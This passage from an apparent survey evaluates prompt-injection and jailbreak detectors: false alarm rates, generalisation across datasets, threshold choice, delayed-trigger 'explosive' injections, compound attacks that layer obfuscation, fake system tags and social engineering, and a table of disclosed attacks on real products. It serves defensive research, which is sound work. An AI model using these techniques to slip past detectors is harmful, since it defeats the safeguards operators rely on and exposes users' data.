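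deepset's detector hardly reacted to the deletions, so something else about the sentences must set it off. Akhi's results suggest what that might be. The detector flagged only one of 20 harmless prompts that used attack vocabulary, such as questions about ignoring whitespace in code. But it flagged all 322 harmless prompts that combined a task with a quoted document. That fits deepset's own description of its data, in which legitimate requests are questions or keyword searches.

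Trigger words had a smaller and less consistent effect on the fine-tuned language models. Li and colleagues tested whether each model would classify a prompt as an injection when told to act as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. With SecAlign, Llama 3 flagged 15.9% of the harmless sentences containing trigger words and none of the ordinary prompts, while Mistral flagged almost none of either. A model's classification of a prompt may also differ from how it responds when a user gives it that prompt as a task.

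Newer systems generally do better on NotInject. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 11.5% of the sentences with three trigger words, while the first version flagged 100%. Among the content filters that *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested, LLaDA-Guard flagged no sentences, and IBM's Granite filter flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These filters look for unsafe content in general, so their low false alarm rates are weak evidence of how well they catch injections. Lakera Guard got worse, flagging 20% of the sentences with three trigger words in 2024 and 58.5% in the later study. It is a commercial service, so a change in the product or its settings could explain the difference.

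*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* measured missed attacks and false alarms together, using 339 attacks from another dataset and the 339 harmless NotInject sentences. Protect AI's second detector caught one of the attacks when its threshold was set to flag 5% of the harmless sentences, and none when it was set to flag 1%.

The same paper shows that a shortcut can improve one test score and sharply lower another. The researchers added features to a simple classifier based on word frequencies. These features marked typical attack phrasing, such as telling a model to disregard its rules. On test data from the training sources, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.92. On the set with NotInject, the share of attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 54% to 5%.

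### False alarms when attacks are rare

In the earlier example, where one prompt in 100 was an attack, a 1% false positive rate made just over half the alarms false. The problem is much worse when attacks are rarer. Suppose that one million prompts include 1,000 attacks, and that a detector has 95% recall and the same false positive rate. It raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share π of prompts are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

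precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one harmless prompt in 1,050, for half the alarms in this example to be correct. NotInject is too small to show that a detector's rate is that low. Even if a detector flagged none of the 339 sentences in NotInject, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate for similar sentences would be about 0.9%.

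Agents make the problem worse because they read many texts during one task. If each harmless text has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an agent that reads 20 of them has an 18% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured this on AgentDojo by running the correct tool calls for 97 tasks without any injections. Protect AI's second detector flagged 30.1% of the outputs, which would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and would have interrupted 2.1%.

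A false alarm may make the user's task fail if the application blocks the text, but it mainly uses extra time and computing if the application sends the text to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, with attacks in 1% of tool outputs and a threshold of 0.5, their standard probes would send 315,000 of every million outputs for a second check. At one second each, these checks would take about 88 hours.

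### Adding harder harmless examples

One remedy is to train on harmless prompts that contain the shortcut, so that it no longer predicts the label. Li and Liu did this for trigger words. They trained a detector, ran every token in its vocabulary through it one at a time, and recorded which ones it classified as attacks. A single token is not an attack on its own, so each flagged token was a likely shortcut. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences with the flagged tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences included.

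The share of NotInject sentences flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Li and Liu's results with different numbers of sentences show a trade-off, although they call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free".

| Harmless sentences added | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
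| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

They report results at only one threshold for each version, so it is unclear how much the extra sentences helped the detector tell attacks from harmless prompts and how much they just made it less likely to flag anything. They also chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same test sets.

The gain on NotInject is probably larger than the gain elsewhere, because the same model wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences from the same instructions. On a different set of difficult harmless prompts, the share flagged fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%. Shire and Kim similarly found that invented examples did not fix false alarms on prompts from public collections.

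This training did not remove a shortcut that shows up on tool outputs. Liu tested PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a plain confirmation that a password had been updated. The format seems partly responsible. When Liu removed the field names from a related set of outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught almost the same share of injections.

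Adding unusual attacks without harmless counterparts can create such shortcuts. Before adding the harmless sentences, Li and Liu added 435 attacks in formats such as tables, web code and log files to a training set of about 75,000 examples. Detection improved from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject sentences flagged rose from 24.8% to 35.7%.

Akhi tried to keep the classifier from relying on position by putting harmless and malicious instructions both inside and after the quoted documents in the training prompts. Guessing the label from position alone was right only 54.4% of the time. The classifier flagged none of the 161 harmless instructions placed after a document, but it flagged about a fifth of the harmless instructions inside one.

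Kale and Vishwanath matched their harmless examples to the attacks more closely. For each attack in one format, they added its clean twin and a look-alike with the same formatting but a harmless notice. They also added ordinary moments from clean runs and some attacks without special formatting. On new tasks in the same applications, the retrained probes flagged a median of 17% of clean twins, down from 80%, and 11% of look-alikes, down from 98%. They still caught 96% of the plain-text attacks, down from 98%. Each kind of example mainly corrected the shortcut it targeted. With clean twins alone, the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes, and with look-alikes alone, they flagged 37% of clean twins.

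Retraining reduced recall more in applications missing from the training data, where the retrained probes caught 58% of plain-text attacks at a threshold of 0.5 and the standard probes caught 95%. For attacks that had fooled the agent, the result depended on how Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold. When they used normal outputs from the training applications, the retrained probes caught 82% and the standard probes 80%. When they used normal outputs from the new application, the retrained probes caught 74% and the standard probes 87%.

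The look-alikes also helped less with formats they did not cover. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the retrained probes flagged 49% of the notices, even in familiar applications.

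## Performance on new datasets and in new applications

Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probes caught far fewer plain-text attacks in applications missing from their training data. Researchers call a mismatch between a classifier's training data and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. It can take several forms:

- New dataset: other people collected the prompts, with their own sources, formatting and labelling rules.
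- New subject: the prompts concern medicine or law, for example, when the training prompts were general conversation.
- New format: the text arrives as a document or a tool's output, when the training prompts were chat messages.
- New attack method: the attacker uses a technique that the training data lacks.

A law firm that installs a ready-made detector in its email assistant may face all of these changes at once. Most published tests also change several things together, so it is often hard to tell which change caused an error.

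### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin tested probes on new datasets using 18 public collections with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the collections came from the same kind of password game, so Fomin merged them, which left 17. The test, called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO), has four steps:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
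4. Repeat until every dataset has had a turn, then pool the scores.

For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts.

| Language model probed | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
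| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a LODO AUC of 0.910, no better than the 8B model's. The true gaps may be a little wider. Fomin chose which layer of the Gemma and Qwen models to probe by its LODO accuracy, which inflates the LODO scores. Some harmless prompts also appear in more than one dataset, so leaving a dataset out did not always remove all its prompts from training.

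The next table gives the Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy on each dataset at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy equals recall on datasets that contain only attacks, and 100% minus the false positive rate on datasets that contain only harmless prompts. For the six datasets with an official test portion, the last column gives the probe's accuracy on that portion after training on the rest of the same dataset. The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts.

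| Dataset | Contents | Share malicious | Accuracy when left out | Accuracy when included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% | |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 100% | 42.8% | |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% | |
| yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 100% | 55.8% | |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% | |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 100% | 98.9% | |
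| LLMail-Inject | Injections in emails | 100% | 71.4% | |
| Mosscap and Gandalf | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| jayavibhav | Mixed | 50% | 69.1% | 94.5% |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 40% | 77.8% | 95.8% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 30% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| deepset | Mixed | 37% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Enron | Company emails | 0% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| 10k_prompts | Varied prompts | 0% | 92.4% | |
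| SoftAge | Prompts to a chatbot | 0% | 95.1% | |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 0% | 98.0% | |
| Dolly | Instructions | 0% | 99.6% | |

Results varied widely between datasets, so the average gap is of limited use to a developer. When Fomin left a dataset out of training, the score on SafeGuard fell by about a point, while the score on jayavibhav fell by 25. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 91% of one and 43% of the other. The harmless instruction datasets were easy in both kinds of test, which lowers the average gap.

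Datasets with only one kind of prompt make it easy for a classifier to learn a dataset's style instead of its attacks, but they don't explain the whole accuracy gap. When Fomin looked only at the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is nearly all attacks, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average in the LODO test.

Results on the same dataset also varied with the language model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. On Llama-3.3-70B the figure was 29%, 65% or 100%, depending on the layer and on how Fomin represented the activations. Cross-validation, the ordinary test, did not reveal these differences, since all four models in the first table had an AUC above 0.99.

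### Traces of the source dataset

One explanation is that the probes learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. To test whether they could, Fomin trained another classifier to name each prompt's source dataset. Using the model's unprocessed activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. Accuracy was 96.6% when it used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

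That result shows only that the information is available. Datasets differ in subject and style, so a good description of a prompt will usually give away its source, whether or not an attack classifier relies on it. Fomin therefore looked at the attack classifier's weights. If feature j has weight wⱼ when the classifier trains on everything, and weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is missing, its retention is

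rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

A retention near 1 means the feature has about the same weight whichever dataset is missing. A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 without one dataset has a retention of 0.03, so nearly all its weight depended on that dataset. A negative value means the feature began to count as evidence for the other label.

Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the Llama share from 14% to 56%. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts. A developer who checked only for that difference would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

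Fomin then tried seven ways to close the gap, six with Llama-3.1-8B and the last with Gemma-3-27B.

| Fix | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
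| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None came close, and the small gain from the first method varied from one training run to the next. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't delete one set and keep the other.

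The gap is well established, but its cause is uncertain, and Fomin explicitly does not claim that shortcuts are responsible. Deleting the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information.

### Ready-made detectors and a judge on the same prompts

Fomin also ran two commercial developers' detectors, from Protect AI and deepset, on the same collection. They failed in opposite ways.

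| | Protect AI, second version | deepset | Fomin's probe, LODO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 0% | 99.8% | 67% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 73.6% | 96.6% | 68% |
| Indirect injections caught | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 68% |
| Password extraction caught | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 4.2% | 82.4% | 6.5% |

Protect AI's detector caught none of the harmful requests, partly because a bare request for something dangerous does not count as an injection. Its 8% detection rate on indirect injections is harder to excuse. deepset's detector caught nearly all the attacks because it flagged almost every prompt, including most of the harmless ones.

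Whether the probe catches more indirect injections than Meta's Prompt Guard 2 depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. At its usual setting, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts and caught 37% of indirect injections. The probe caught 67% at a threshold of 0.5, but with far more false alarms. When Fomin raised the threshold until the probe also flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught only 20.5% of the injections. Fomin writes in the introduction that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at equal false positive rates, but the paper's results show the reverse.

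An LLM judge needs no training examples, so it can't overfit to them, but its results can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge with four sets of instructions on 10,054 prompts from three injection datasets and three harmless ones.

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
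| Mention of indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The security analyst flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, which undercuts its otherwise impressive results. A fifth set of instructions asked the judge to reason before answering, and it ran out of space before reaching a verdict on the attacks. This was a small model from 2024, and a stronger judge may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a score for an LLM judge means little without the instructions used to produce it.

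### No detector wins everywhere

If one kind of detector always came out ahead, a developer could at least choose it and accept the loss on new data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* suggests that the choice isn't so simple. Its researchers trained several classifiers on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset's dataset, repeating the work with three random splits. They then tested them on other prompts from those sources and on three outside sets:

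- 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca
- 339 injections and the 339 harmless NotInject sentences, which contain words common in attacks
- 3,986 prompts from Qualifire, half of them attacks

The table shows the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Training sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
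|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| Sentence embeddings | 71% | 41% | 10% | 24% |
| RoBERTa | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| DeBERTa | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| Protect AI, second version | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, did best on the training sources and on HarmBench and Alpaca. On the set that included NotInject, a simple classifier based on word counts beat it. Protect AI's detector, which the researchers used without modification, came last on that set but first on Qualifire. DeBERTa's 60% is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

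The researchers set the threshold for these figures separately on each test set, so badly placed thresholds can't explain the losses. The detectors must have become worse at ranking attacks above harmless prompts. The tiny training set may be partly responsible. A change in definition may also contribute, because AdvBench consists of harmful requests, while Qualifire's attacks are mostly attempts to get round a model's rules. A classifier that learned to detect harmful topics from AdvBench would have few useful cues in Qualifire.

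### New subjects and new formats

Shire and Kim changed the subject and the format separately. They trained three classifiers on 27,093 prompts: one based on word frequencies, one on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and one on DeBERTa. From existing collections, they took 250 harmless texts for each of four subjects (medical questions, European Court of Human Rights judgments, financial questions and program code). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 250 attacks in the vocabulary of each subject.

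| Subject | DistilBERT: false alarms | DistilBERT: attacks caught | Word frequencies: false alarms | Word frequencies: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

In medicine and finance, both classifiers worked almost as well as before. In law they still caught the attacks but flagged a quarter of the harmless texts. In code, DistilBERT raised few false alarms and missed more than half the attacks. An operator would need a different remedy for each of these failures, and an average over the four subjects would hide both. (DistilBERT's false alarm rate in law also varied widely between training runs.)

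The words the simpler classifier learned may partly explain its trouble with law. "Internal", "guidelines" and "directives" all push its score towards "attack", and they are common in legal writing.

The high detection rates may be misleading. One model wrote all the attacks under the same instructions, while the harmless texts came from other sources, so the attacks may be more alike than real ones. In Shire and Kim's main test set, DeBERTa's F1 score was 0.997 on prompts that GPT-4o-mini generated from templates and 0.983 on the rest. Attacks written by people who work in law or medicine might be harder to detect.

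Changing the format hurt performance more. Shire and Kim put 333 harmless prompts, most of which discuss security or AI, into three new formats. DeBERTa flagged 72% of them when they appeared inside JSON (a format that software tools use for their outputs), 80% when other text surrounded them, and 92% when they began with a line resembling a system prompt. The prompts were already difficult, since DeBERTa flagged 38% of the unaltered prompts in the full set they came from, but the new formats roughly doubled that rate.

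The last alteration is a debatable test of false alarms. In PIAtlas, text that imitates a system message counts as structural spoofing, so a detector may be right to flag it. Shire and Kim also had no independent check that the altered prompts were still harmless. The JSON result is more worrying because agents read JSON all the time.

DeBERTa also flagged their unaltered harmless prompts more often when the prompts came from a collection absent from the training data. The set has 600 prompts written for the benchmark, in groups such as security lessons and role-play, and 872 from three public collections. A second annotator, who could not see the original labels, agreed on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 of 200 cases. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly. The training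 data included paraphrases of other OpenAssistant and Dolly prompts but nothing from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Part of that difference comes from wording. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that told the model to act as someone, imagine a situation or run something, and 25% of the others. After Shire and Kim controlled for this wording, the source still had a smaller effect of its own. They did not retrain the classifier without one of the familiar sources, which would test that effect directly.

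### An application with its own definition of an attack

A new application can also change what counts as an attack. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, studied a platform on which medical students interview simulated patients. There, a "jailbreak" is any message that pushes the conversation towards unprofessional, unsafe or irrelevant behaviour. One student asked about a patient's family history and then whether there were any clowns in it. The annotators labelled that as a jailbreak, although it is not the kind of message that general-purpose detectors are designed to flag.

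The team trained BERT-type models to rate each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethics and distraction. A second classifier turned the four ratings into a verdict. The data consisted of 2,302 messages from 158 conversations, and the team set aside 11 whole conversations for the final test.

With logistic regression as the second classifier, precision was 92% in cross-validation and 70% on the new conversations. Most of the drop came from a smaller share of jailbreaks in the new conversations, where they made up 61 of the 281 messages (22%). The published scores imply that about half the messages in cross-validation were jailbreaks. This difference alone would have lowered precision to about 77%. The rest of the drop came from a fall in recall from 90% to 85% and a rise in the false positive rate from about 7% to 10%.

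The cross-validation scores were probably too high as well, because the models that produced the ratings had trained on the same conversations. The final test is also small, with 22 false alarms in total.

Several errors came from the application's unusual rules. The classifier missed a polite instruction to listen to a patient's forehead, which sounds medical but makes no clinical sense. It also missed students who politely asked for the answer they were supposed to work out. Nguyen and colleagues blame some other errors on the labels, because annotators had marked reasonable clinical questions as jailbreaks. They did not test a general detector on the platform, but one trained on public jailbreaks would have had no examples of most of this behaviour.

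### New attack methods

The evidence on new types of jailbreak is more encouraging, at least when everything else stays the same. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* reports an AUC of 0.997 for a BERT classifier in an ordinary test. The researchers then left one type of jailbreak at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on that type.

| Type missing from training | Share caught |
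|---|---|
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Posing as a superior model | 100% |
| "Sudo mode", a pretended administrator setting | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 96% |
| Moral argument for breaking the rules | 92% |

The AUC was at least 0.99 in every case. Three of the types (the superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking) belong to one family, so the training data still included types similar to each. Moral arguments had no similar types in the training data and had the lowest result, though at 92% it was still fairly high.

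This test is easier than it sounds because nearly all the jailbreaks came from one collection, which also supplied the harmless prompts, so any feature peculiar to that collection could still help. The researchers had also labelled only a few hundred jailbreaks by hand, including just ten moral arguments, and used another classifier, with accuracy a little over 80%, to label the rest by type. Some prompts of the type meant to be left out were therefore probably still in the training data.

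Fomin ran a harsher version of the LODO test, leaving out every dataset in a category at once. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because the probe could no longer train on AdvBench when tested on HarmBench, or the reverse. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, accuracy was only about a point lower than in the LODO test, so training on other datasets of the same kind had evidently helped little. On LLMail-Inject, accuracy even rose by 10 points when the other two sets of indirect injections were also left out of training. Adding more examples of an attack category may not help if they have misleading features of their own.

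Some new attacks evade existing detectors. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied what they call explosive prompts, which are injections that tell an agent to wait for a trigger, such as the user saying thanks, before doing anything harmful. Prompt Guard 2 and two other detectors caught at most 52.7% of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

The team's own detector, DeFuse, shows how well a classifier can do on a narrow task. Half of its 7,844 training examples were Enron emails, and half were explosive prompts from a generator. The generator combined 32 sentence patterns, 10 words such as "when" and "once", 24 triggers and 104 malicious goals to make about 800,000 possible prompts. DeFuse had an AUC of 0.9994. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it cut the share of attacks that made an agent carry out a harmful action from 34.3% to 3.0%.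 Retraining existing types of detector on the same data cut that share to about 8%, so the training examples mattered more than DeFuse's design.

DeFuse's training set has one source for each label, so a dataset's style can predict the label. The classifier seems to have worked because explosive prompts share a conditional structure that is rare in ordinary documents. The test attacks also came from the same generator as the training attacks, though the documents around them did not. Szczepaniak and colleagues say that DeFuse relies on the surface form of the text and that they have not hardened it against attackers who adapt. They also found that it needs different thresholds for documents of different lengths, despite its almost perfect AUC.

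### Why a ranking can transfer when a threshold does not

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A threshold depends on their actual values, which can all move together when the data changes. Take a linear probe, which computes

z = w · x + b

for a prompt with activations x, and flags the prompt if z is above some threshold. Suppose that a new format adds the same vector δ to the activations of every prompt. Then every z changes by w · δ. No prompt overtakes another, so the AUC stays the same, but the threshold is now in the wrong place.

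As an invented example, suppose the z values of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of attacks are the same but with mean 4. The developer picks a threshold of 2.33.

| | AUC | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 0.998 | 95% | 1% |
| All values 1.5 higher | 0.998 | 99.9% | 20% |
| All values 1.5 lower | 0.998 | 57% | 0.006% |

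The pattern also occurs in real shifts, although these are messier. On Qualifire, the RoBERTa classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* had a higher AUC than the one based on sentence embeddings (0.840 against 0.803), but it was less accurate (68% against 72%) at the thresholds the researchers had chosen on the training sources. They suspect that RoBERTa's scores were poorly calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.9 did not correspond to a 90% chance of an attack, but they did not test this.

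In the LODO test, the best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. These differences in score scale may also explain part of the drop in Fomin's AUC. Each of the 17 test datasets had its own separately trained classifier, and the pooled AUC compares scores from all of them. If one classifier gives higher scores to all prompts, the pooled AUC falls even when every classifier ranks its own test prompts well. This can't explain the whole drop, because ranking within a dataset was sometimes poor too. The AUC was 0.994 within SafeGuard but 0.655 within BIPIA.

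The best threshold can vary even between training runs. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. This made little difference on familiar prompts, which nearly all scored close to 0 or 1. But validation data from the training sources is almost no help in deciding how to classify an unfamiliar prompt that scores 0.4.

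Document length is another common cause. Many detectors split a long document into pieces and keep the highest score, as Fomin did with Prompt Guard 2. False alarms add up over the pieces, as they do over the texts an agent reads. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless document of ten pieces has a 9.6% chance. To bring that back to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless pieces exceed it, and the detector would probably miss more attacks in short documents.

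An operator can set the threshold for a new application without collecting any attacks, because the false positive rate depends only on harmless prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts from that application, the operator could choose a threshold that flags ten of them, and the true false positive rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. The operator would have to make sure that the sample contained no attacks, and would still not know what share of attacks the detector catches in the new application.

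Changing the threshold can't separate harmless prompts from attacks with equal or lower scores. About a third of Shire and Kim's difficult harmless prompts scored above 0.9 with DeBERTa, as high as many real attacks. No threshold that kept the F1 score on ordinary test data at 0.95 or more brought false alarms on the public prompts below 22.6% on average. Shire and Kim also rescaled the scores to improve calibration, which roughly halved the calibration error but didn't change the false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. The method divides every raw score by the same positive number. A raw score of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the division doesn't change a score's sign, so no prompt crosses that threshold. The prompts also stay in the same order, so no other threshold can do better than before.

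Shire and Kim say that this over-defence is not a ranking failure, because DeBERTa ranks attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly. But they measured that ranking on ordinary test data, without the difficult prompts. An operator whose users often discuss security would have to change the ranking itself, most likely by retraining on harmless prompts from those users.

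## Attacks that combine several methods

A compound attack uses two or more techniques. A classifier may have been trained on examples of each technique but never on examples that combine them. The number of techniques counted in a prompt depends partly on the taxonomy. For example, a prompt that claims false authority and sets a fictional scene falls into two PIAtlas classes, but it would fall into one if Damianakis and Psounis had merged social engineering with scenario framing.

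### How techniques combine

Attackers can combine techniques in three ways:

- Side by side: each technique has its own words, such as a sentence claiming authority next to a sentence forbidding a refusal.
- Layered: the techniques share the same words, as when an attacker writes a role-play and then encodes it.
- Spread over turns: the attacker uses different techniques in different messages. A slow escalation that relies on one technique throughout takes several turns but isn't compound.

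*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, builds its attacks from similar parts. A "core strategy" carries the harmful request. "Augmentations", such as a persona, are added alongside it, "transformations" rewrite the text in another form, and "follow-ups" are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply.

PIAtlas uses slightly different boundaries. Damianakis and Psounis attach each class to the shortest stretch of text that shows it, and only obfuscation can share its words with another class. A persona inside a fake system tag therefore counts as two techniques side by side, because the tag is structural spoofing and the words inside it are scenario framing. They treat the arrangement of turns as delivery, which PIAtlas doesn't classify.

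As a harmless example, suppose a bakery's chatbot may discuss only bread, and a user wants it to name a colour. The table outlines a compound attack, describing its wording rather than quoting it.

| Part | Content | Technique | How it combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1, opening | [claim to own the bakery] | Social engineering | Beside the scene |
| Message 1, middle | [scene in which the chatbot plays a painter] | Scenario framing | Beside the claim |
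| Message 1, end | [painter's cue containing REQUEST, spelled backwards] | Obfuscation | Layered on the scene and the request |
| Message 2 | [ban on refusing] | Output coercion | In a later turn |

A detector that can't read reversed text would still read the claim and the start of the scene, but not the request. One that checks only the latest message would miss everything except the ban on refusing.

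"Compound" had a narrower meaning in HackAPrompt, the 2023 hacking competition. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier (2024) wrote that the most common successful strategy in the competition seemed to be the "compound instruction attack". The example is a prompt asking a model to print a set phrase without a full stop. Damianakis and Psounis class this as a plain command, since it is a single command with a condition attached.

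### How often attackers combine techniques

Damianakis and Psounis say that combining methods is the norm. The median template in their curated set has two classes and three techniques, and only 38.3% of templates have a single class. But these figures include the instruction manipulation class, which almost every template has because a bare command is enough to qualify. The request itself also usually counts as one technique, a plain command.

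A stricter test is to count only templates with at least two classes besides instruction manipulation. Their share is about the same as the share with three or more classes in total, 23.5%. Agent Security Bench lowers that figure because its 2,000 templates consist of five wordings, three with one class each and two with two classes each. The middle column below excludes these templates.

| Classes per template | All curated templates | Without Agent Security Bench | LLMail-Inject sample |
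|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38% | 22% | 4% |
| Two | 38% | 37% | 19% |
| Three or more | 24% | 41% | 77% |

The share of clearly compound attacks in the benchmarks is 24% or 41%, depending on whether five wordings are counted 2,000 times. It is much higher (77%) in LLMail-Inject, where contestants were trying to get past working defences. Correcting for labelling errors with the first author's labels lowers the 24% to 20% and the 77% to 75%.

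Contestants had a good reason to combine techniques, since one might get a message past a filter and another might get the model behind it to comply. The people who built the benchmark had no live filter to get past. The earlier cautions about relying on this one contest apply here too.

The most frequent pairs of classes need the same scrutiny. The last column of the next table shows how many curated templates would contain each pair if the classes occurred independently.

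| Pair of classes | Templates | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation and structural spoofing | 1,633 | 1,633 |
| Instruction manipulation and social engineering | 1,360 | 1,365 |
| Instruction manipulation and scenario framing | 626 | 629 |
| Social engineering and scenario framing | 482 | 187 |
| Structural spoofing and social engineering | 428 | 486 |

The three largest pairs are common only because almost every template has the instruction class. Social engineering and scenario framing do seem to be linked, since they appear together more than twice as often as expected by chance. But most templates with scenario framing come from BrowseSafe, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers. Of its 1,079 templates, 82% have social engineering and 51% have scenario framing, so about 450 would have both by chance. The link may reflect how the BrowseSafe attacks were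 written rather than a general habit among attackers.

### Combinations in disclosed attacks

Damianakis and Psounis analysed thirteen attacks on real products, which became public between 2024 and 2026. All thirteen use instruction manipulation, and the table lists the other classes each attack belongs to.

| Attack | Product | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI data theft | Slack | Structural spoofing |
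| Computer Use hijack | Anthropic's Claude | Obfuscation, scenario framing |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Social engineering |
| Comet takeover | Perplexity's Comet browser | None |
| "YOLO mode" | GitHub Copilot | None (obfuscation in a variant) |
| CamoLeak | GitHub Copilot Chat | Output coercion |
| Omnibox injection | OpenAI's Atlas browser | Structural spoofing |
| Page-text hijack | OpenAI's Atlas browser | None |
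| Files API data theft | Claude and Claude Cowork | None (structural spoofing in a variant) |
| OpenClaw implant | The agent OpenClaw | Structural spoofing |
| RoguePilot | GitHub Copilot | Output coercion |
| "Claudy Day" | Claude's website | Structural spoofing, social engineering |
| "Comment and Control" | Three coding agents | Structural spoofing, scenario framing |

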